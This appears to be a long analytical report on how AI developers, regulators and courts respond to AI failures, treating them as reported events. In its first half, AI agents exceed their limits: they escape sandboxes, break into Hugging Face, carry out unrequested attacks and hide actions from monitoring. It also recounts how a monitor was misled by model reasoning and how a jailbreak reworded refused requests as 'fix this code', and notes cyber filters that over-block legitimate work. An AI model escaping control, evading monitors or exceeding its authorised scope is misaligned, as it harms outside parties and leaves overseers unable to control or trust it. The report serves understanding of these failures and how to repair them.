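This is much broader than the July patch, and it cost more than a company would need to spend if it only wanted better headlines. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in.

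### The second escape

On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and got onto the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached a third-party chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for a second time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links this pause to agents that had probed government websites.

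The escape was brief and limited, while the agents in July had continued for days. But it was the same kind of failure, in the part of the system that OpenAI had just strengthened. After July the company had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, keeping some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it had its own AI agents attack the remaining connections, they found weaknesses in almost every one. The August isolation had therefore closed many routes to the internet but left the system open to the same kind of failure.

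In October OpenAI went further, announcing that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) explains that the models will use stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that training had restarted on 1 October.

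Members of the public had been asking for this all along. In September an OpenAI security engineer complained on X that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company to unplug its models. He replied that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. He thought it would practically mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI found a less burdensome way by copying part of the web, but only after a second failure. Microsoft had similarly stopped work on Windows only after a second worm.

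Training a model offline does not remove the cause of these incidents. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so the model will eventually get the access it lacked in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company relies more on the model's own behaviour as it gives the model wider access.

### Did the models themselves improve?

OpenAI built a test from the July incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack targets outside its instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none.

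A different test gave a much worse result. TNW reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on outsiders through software they would install. Sol did so in 6.3%. The gap partly reflects skill, because Astra is a better hacker than Sol and will finish more of the attacks it starts. But skill can't explain why Astra went beyond its instructions in more than a quarter of these runs when it never did so in the other test.

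The institute's test serves as a held-out variant, and its result suggests OpenAI's training fixed failures close to the July incident but not the whole class. Anthropic had found the same when it trained models on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. OpenAI had some reason to expect better, because it had reported in a July post about models that work for long periods that improving on tests built from real incidents had made a model safer in actual use.

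The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently had the same weakness. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorized scope. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. After the 2025 sycophancy episode, it had promised to hold models back over bad behaviour, and this time it did, giving up a planned October release.

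OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. This may be the broadest change because it doesn't depend on predicting the next failure. But OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision.

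### What outsiders have checked

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research examined the July incident for OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. The period they studied ran from 26 June to 13 July according to Redwood Research, but from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both periods exclude the warning signs in May and all the repairs made after the break-in.

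OpenAI could redact *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air crash investigators.

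The same two organizations also tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Readers cannot judge how broad those patches were because the public received only a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

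METR has since proposed a more demanding kind of investigation, which would take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders should ask which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. The second question matters most for determining whether a developer is fixing the causes or only patching one failure, but reviewers can't answer it if their review ends before the repairs begin.

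### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems in three cybersecurity tests. The partner that built the tests had told Claude it had no internet access but had left the connection on by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given internet access to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-use model.

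Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's response to its incidents. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, state what is off limits, and confirm that each exercise can be solved. These rules apply to every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, even though all four incidents that Anthropic eventually found came from one partner's tests. The company therefore addressed the whole class of failure instead of only correcting that partner's settings.

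In early April, Anthropic also began reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of work prompted by the growing abilities of its models. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. In April the company also froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated those only after repairs. These efforts began before the publicity in July, so they could not have been a response to it. The work was thorough but left a large gap, since Anthropic had given little attention to monitoring tests run by outsiders.

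To test whether faulty training rewards cause this kind of behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that removing such environments addresses at least part of the root cause of the OpenAI incident.

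The cause of Anthropic's own incidents is less clear. In July the company called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Claude Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real, and when researchers reran the incident with clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Disconnecting the internet would have been most of the fix under the July explanation, but the later assessment implies that the model also needed fixing. Anthropic could not find a definitive root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

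Newer models did better in simulated versions of the tests, as this selection of results shows.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

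The fall from 82% to about a third on the hacking exercise only returns the newest models to the range of the older ones, because Mythos 5 was an outlier. The improvement in the second column is more convincing. Neither change can be credited to a targeted repair of biased reasoning, because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the investigation. Anthropic suspects that better training environments helped.

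The same assessment shows a weakness in monitoring that is also relevant to OpenAI. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's monitoring also examines actions and the model's internal activity, which may protect it, but a monitor that relies on a model's explanations can repeat the model's mistakes.

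### Could one company have warned another?

The dates show who could have learned from whom.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer recognized it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | September |
| The earliest of the three cases Anthropic first disclosed | April | After its review began on 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet | 26 May | Late May, by one team | After the July break-in |
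| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |

Anthropic's first two known incidents came before OpenAI's. A prompt warning in January or April might have led OpenAI to watch its tests more closely, but Anthropic couldn't give one because it hadn't noticed the incidents. According to a letter published by the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, the April case went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

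OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and it found three incidents within a week. That hurried search missed the January case, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI reviewed its own agents' activity and, as a result, notified more than 100 organizations. These searches looked for failures related to a known one, as Stone recommended for software flaws.

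By 10 August Meta had also reported models escaping sandboxes in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI had less excuse in September, when a configuration error let its model out of a test environment. Anthropic had explained on 30 July that such an error could leave a supposedly sealed environment open, and on 31 August, three weeks before OpenAI's incident, it had advised checking the configuration before every test.

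### Why the companies paused

OpenAI said it slowed development in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Sam Altman said that no single incident had prompted the decision and that the company's best models had shown varying degrees of misalignment, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Companies like to present decisions that hurt their business as matters of principle, so the timing is better evidence of why OpenAI slowed down than its statements are.

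OpenAI first shut down the agents on 20 July, a day before it revealed its role, so public pressure can't have been the main reason for stopping them. By then the agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This harm to the company gave it the kind of incentive that Anderson thought banks needed before they would take fraud seriously. A break-in that harmed only Hugging Face would have been a better test of the effect of publicity.

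OpenAI's own policy may also have required the August pause. Safety experts told Fortune in July that the models might have crossed a threshold at which the policy required a pause in development, in which case OpenAI paused late.

Expected regulation probably mattered less at first. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the break-in. It would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A developer facing this bill has good reason to show that it can stop voluntarily, but the bill doesn't explain why OpenAI spent so much on monitoring and changed how it rewards its models.

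Anthropic faced the same press and Congress, yet it announced in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents this as a clear split between two companies preparing to sell shares to the public. In practice the difference was smaller, since Anthropic halted some tests and training. The remaining difference is consistent with each company's exposure. OpenAI's agents had broken into its research systems, while Anthropic's had gone out through a partner's open connection.

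Publicity seems to have had more influence on what followed the first shutdown. It led Anthropic to review its old transcripts and brought outside investigators into OpenAI. It also made it much harder to treat a second escape as a minor technical fault. In May, when no one outside was watching, OpenAI had left the training running after seeing an agent reach the internet.

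## Laws and government orders: what must follow a failure

A government can make a developer respond to a failure that customers and journalists would have ignored. Whether the repair is broad depends on what the government asks for and whether anyone checks. In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model over a single jailbreak.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got the model to give restricted information about cyberattacks. On Friday evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The order covered foreigners living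 in America, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. By Sacks's account, Anthropic had a chance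 to fix the fault but didn't think it was worth fixing, while by the source's account nobody had told the company what to fix.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon research after Anthropic gave her a copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took programs with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable 5 to review them for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, with several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software.

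Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also produced code that exploited a flaw. But all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the comparison. More than one group of experts also reached a similar view. SC Media reported that security professionals described models of this type in an open letter as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

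The government's defenders can reply that it had to act before it knew all this. Officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though press reports did not establish what evidence the officials had. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, denied in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been any jailbreak. He still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked, and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency.

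### Why the order rewarded a narrow patch

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company published no figure for similar techniques that were not in the classifier's training data. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

As in the earlier worked example, Anthropic had good reason to choose the quickest repair while Fable 5 was offline. The only known complaint was about one technique. A long search for the cause would have delayed the model's return, and Anthropic did not agree that there was a serious fault to find.

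The order also set no standard that a broader repair could have met. One official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which no change to the model could have achieved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. A developer that doesn't know what the regulator wants will at least fix the example the regulator has seen.

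The new classifier reaches well beyond Amazon's prompts, but much of what it additionally catches is legitimate work. It flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, and Fable 5 hands those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A patch that adds narrow protection can evidently still cause broad inconvenience. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that flagging legitimate work was exactly the harm she had predicted.

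Anthropic had set its cyber filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter should still reach only low-risk material. By the company's account, Amazon's technique got no further than this margin, so the original class-level defence had worked. On that account, the order penalized Anthropic for a failure in the part of its defence meant to absorb failures. Other developers could conclude that a wide margin will not count in their favour, or that they need a wider one.

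Moussouris expects the second reaction. She writes that every American developer is now under pressure to make its filters oversensitive to avoid a similar order. The threat of suspension also encouraged broader repairs before launch in the worked example. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. This is some evidence that the order affected other companies, although the request alone may have been enough to make OpenAI limit the release.

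The order did not apply to the developer with the weakest safeguards. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while two competitors' models were easily broken. These tests came after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they can't show how the June version would have done. An administration official had said Fable 5 was treated differently because no other model on the market was as capable. That is a sensible reason to watch one model more closely, but it means a less capable competitor could neglect its safeguards without fear of the same treatment.

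### What Anthropic agreed to afterwards

The terms for Fable 5's return covered more than the patch. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

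Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share new safeguards for independent testing, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It set up a team to watch around the clock for reported jailbreaks. Early access is probably the most useful of these measures, because officials who test safeguards before a launch can try jailbreak variants that no user has reported.

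But the published terms do not require Anthropic to explain why a jailbreak worked or to show that a repair stops similar ones. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, did examine the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring, but it makes the suspension harder to justify as a way of improving Fable 5.

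Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no company could release a new model. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter oversight of AI, asked for much the same thing in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

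### A score for how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the difficulty in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that it is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first.

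The draft Anthropic published in July scores a cyber jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total score determines the level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

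A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A developer that uses the scale to set priorities will therefore deal with broad jailbreaks first. The scale could also help judge a repair if someone scored the jailbreak again afterwards. The scores below are invented.

| State of the jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
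| Posted online, works on many targets | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Posted wording blocked, but an obvious rewording works | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Blocked on all targets except one | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Blocked, except for versions that take a specialist months to find | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Blocking only the posted wording doesn't help the developer here, because a technique that is very easy to find gets the same discoverability score as one that is already public. The score falls only when the fix covers more targets or makes the remaining variants hard to find, and a good fix for the whole class would do both.

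Other features of the scale also encourage patches. Publicity raises the discoverability score, so a widely shared jailbreak can outrank a broader one that a researcher has kept confidential. That may be the right order in an emergency, but it also rewards developers for keeping reports secret. Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's score can fall without the developer repairing anything. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

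A jailbreak with zero capability gain is also rated level 0 without further scoring. Anthropic says its tests showed that Amazon's jailbreak gave users nothing that weaker models didn't. If so, it would get that rating, and a government following the scale would not have acted against Fable 5. That may well be the correct result, but it is convenient for the company that drafted the scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own version with four similar dimensions (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). Governments would have more reason to trust a scale if people the developers don't employ assigned the scores.

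### What the statutes require

The American order rested on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Three newer laws deal with AI failures directly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest developers.

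| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Largely modelled on California's |
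| **Deadline for a first report** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Must the developer find the cause?** | Yes, under the Code | No | No |
| **Does anyone check the repair?** | Not routinely, but the Commission can test a model and demand changes | No | Not as part of the report |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
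| **Enforceable from** | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the European Code calls for a root cause analysis. The developer must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also report related patterns, such as near misses, which pushes it to look for other failures of the same kind, and describe what it has done or intends to do in response.

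The Code's timetable also allows for both a quick patch and a slower repair. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If developers had to report the cause within two days, they would mostly be guessing. The state laws require only a quick notice, which gives the developer no reason to keep investigating after filing it.

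Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require developers to reduce serious risks, and order a model off the market. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But a company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show that it meets the Act's more general duties another way. The Act itself mentions corrective measures but does not require a root cause analysis.

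These triggers exclude most publicized failures. A chatbot that recommends glue on pizza or praises Hitler has probably not caused a reportable incident under any of the three, and neither had Fable 5 when the government suspended it. Because the laws cover disasters, they have little effect on how a developer responds to an embarrassing failure, unless the developer treats it as a warning of something worse.

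A second mechanism in SB 53 may matter more for ordinary repairs. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they will respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. This could turn a promise about release rules, such as OpenAI's after the sycophancy episode, into a legal duty. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

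### Grok's sexualized images

A scandal can also lead legislators to ban a whole class of output. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

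xAI's first restriction concerned who could use the feature. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make such images free of charge in Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office objected that this only turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes on the site, whoever asked, and that it would block such images elsewhere in countries where they were illegal.

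Nine Reuters journalists then ran what was in effect a held-out test. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month. Competing chatbots refused the same kind of request. Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such images by then, so the restrictions had worked much better in public than in private use.

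This is better evidence of narrow patching than Grok's antisemitic posts were, because the later failures involved the same request and the same product within weeks of the repair. xAI can't plausibly have lacked the means to make its model refuse, since its competitors' models did. The simplest explanation is that it repaired the part that was causing the outcry. It may also have wanted to keep a permissive image generator, which it had advertised as an attraction.

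Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January and restored access after receiving assurances. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. Each was working with laws written before anyone could generate an undressed image of a stranger by replying to a post, and had to argue that the duties in those laws covered the practice.

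The European Union then amended its AI Act. The amendments, which took effect in July 2026, ban AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. When the European Parliament proposed the ban in March, it exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover.

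Limiting the feature to subscribers would not satisfy such a rule, because the system must not produce the images, whichever app or wording a person uses. That gives a developer a reason to test variants before a regulator does. If regulators judge safeguards by retrying the prompts from January, xAI could pass with a patch for those prompts. The Reuters test is a better model because it used new photographs and new stories.

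Campaigners had complained for years about purpose-built "nudifying" apps, so Grok was not the only reason for the ban. But Grok made the same abuse possible in a mainstream product with a famous owner. The ban also covers small apps that never made the news, which xAI could not have fixed by repairing Grok.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

A lawsuit, by contrast, makes a developer pay for harm to one person. If developers respond to liability as Anderson's banks did, they should make better repairs.

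In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one had stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November.

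On the day the first suit was filed, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that safety training could weaken as a conversation grew long. A model might suggest a hotline the first time someone mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. By describing a general fault, OpenAI came much closer to a root cause than it would have by promising to block particular phrases.

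Within weeks, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer. In late September it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in serious distress. In October it updated GPT-5 with the help of mental health experts, and reported that the updated model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, to apply stricter rules to minors who had not said they were minors.

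Together these changes cover a large class of failures, including many that no lawsuit had described. The litigation doesn't fully explain the changes, because OpenAI had been consulting doctors before the Raines sued, and the press covered the deaths heavily. But the company said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in crises had led it to publish its plans sooner, so outside events affected at least the timing. OpenAI's reliability figures come from its own tests.

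Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Like Google's suspension of pictures of people, this restriction stopped every variant of the fault for the people it covered, but it also blocked many harmless uses. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

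Lawsuits, unlike public criticism, can uncover the cause of a failure. A company has to hand over internal documents, and in a defective design case the court considers whether a safer design was available. The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before their son's death. If a court accepted that, the fault would lie in a decision about training, and adding another filter would do little to correct it.

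California law gives developers mixed incentives to make repairs after a failure. Courts there generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make one. But since a 1974 ruling, *Ault v. International Harvester*, plaintiffs can use such improvements in strict product liability claims, where they don't have to prove negligence. The Raines brought both negligence and strict liability claims. A developer facing a strict liability suit therefore has some reason to hesitate before making an obvious repair, though leaving the fault in place would expose it to further suits and be much worse for its users.

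A California law, SB 243, also addresses part of this dispute. Since January 2026, it has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Like the European ban on intimate images, the law covers companies that have never had a publicized failure.

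### Voluntary promises and duties that have not begun

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures since the Fable 5 order. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press. An auditor with enough access could check whether companies fix more than the reported failures. But the accord is not legally binding, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor is tempted to pick a lenient one, the same problem Anderson saw in the Common Criteria.

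The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can do more. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that announces a thorough repair after making a narrow one. Its settlements over privacy and data security have often required 20 years of outside assessments, longer than any AI model is likely to stay in use. A similar settlement would give a developer a reason to care about recurring failures long after the press had lost interest. But an investigation may end without action, and companies can avoid the risk of deceiving anyone by saying little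 about their repairs.

Several of the strongest duties have not started yet. New York's reporting rules begin on 1 January 2027, a month after the European ban on intimate images takes effect. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI only since August, too short a time for a contested case.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will take effect last, because the July amendments postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules include the clearest legal duty to repair. After a serious incident, the company must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A developer used to changing its system prompt at short notice would have to tell the regulator before making such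 a change, and the regulator could then ask what the change would conceal.
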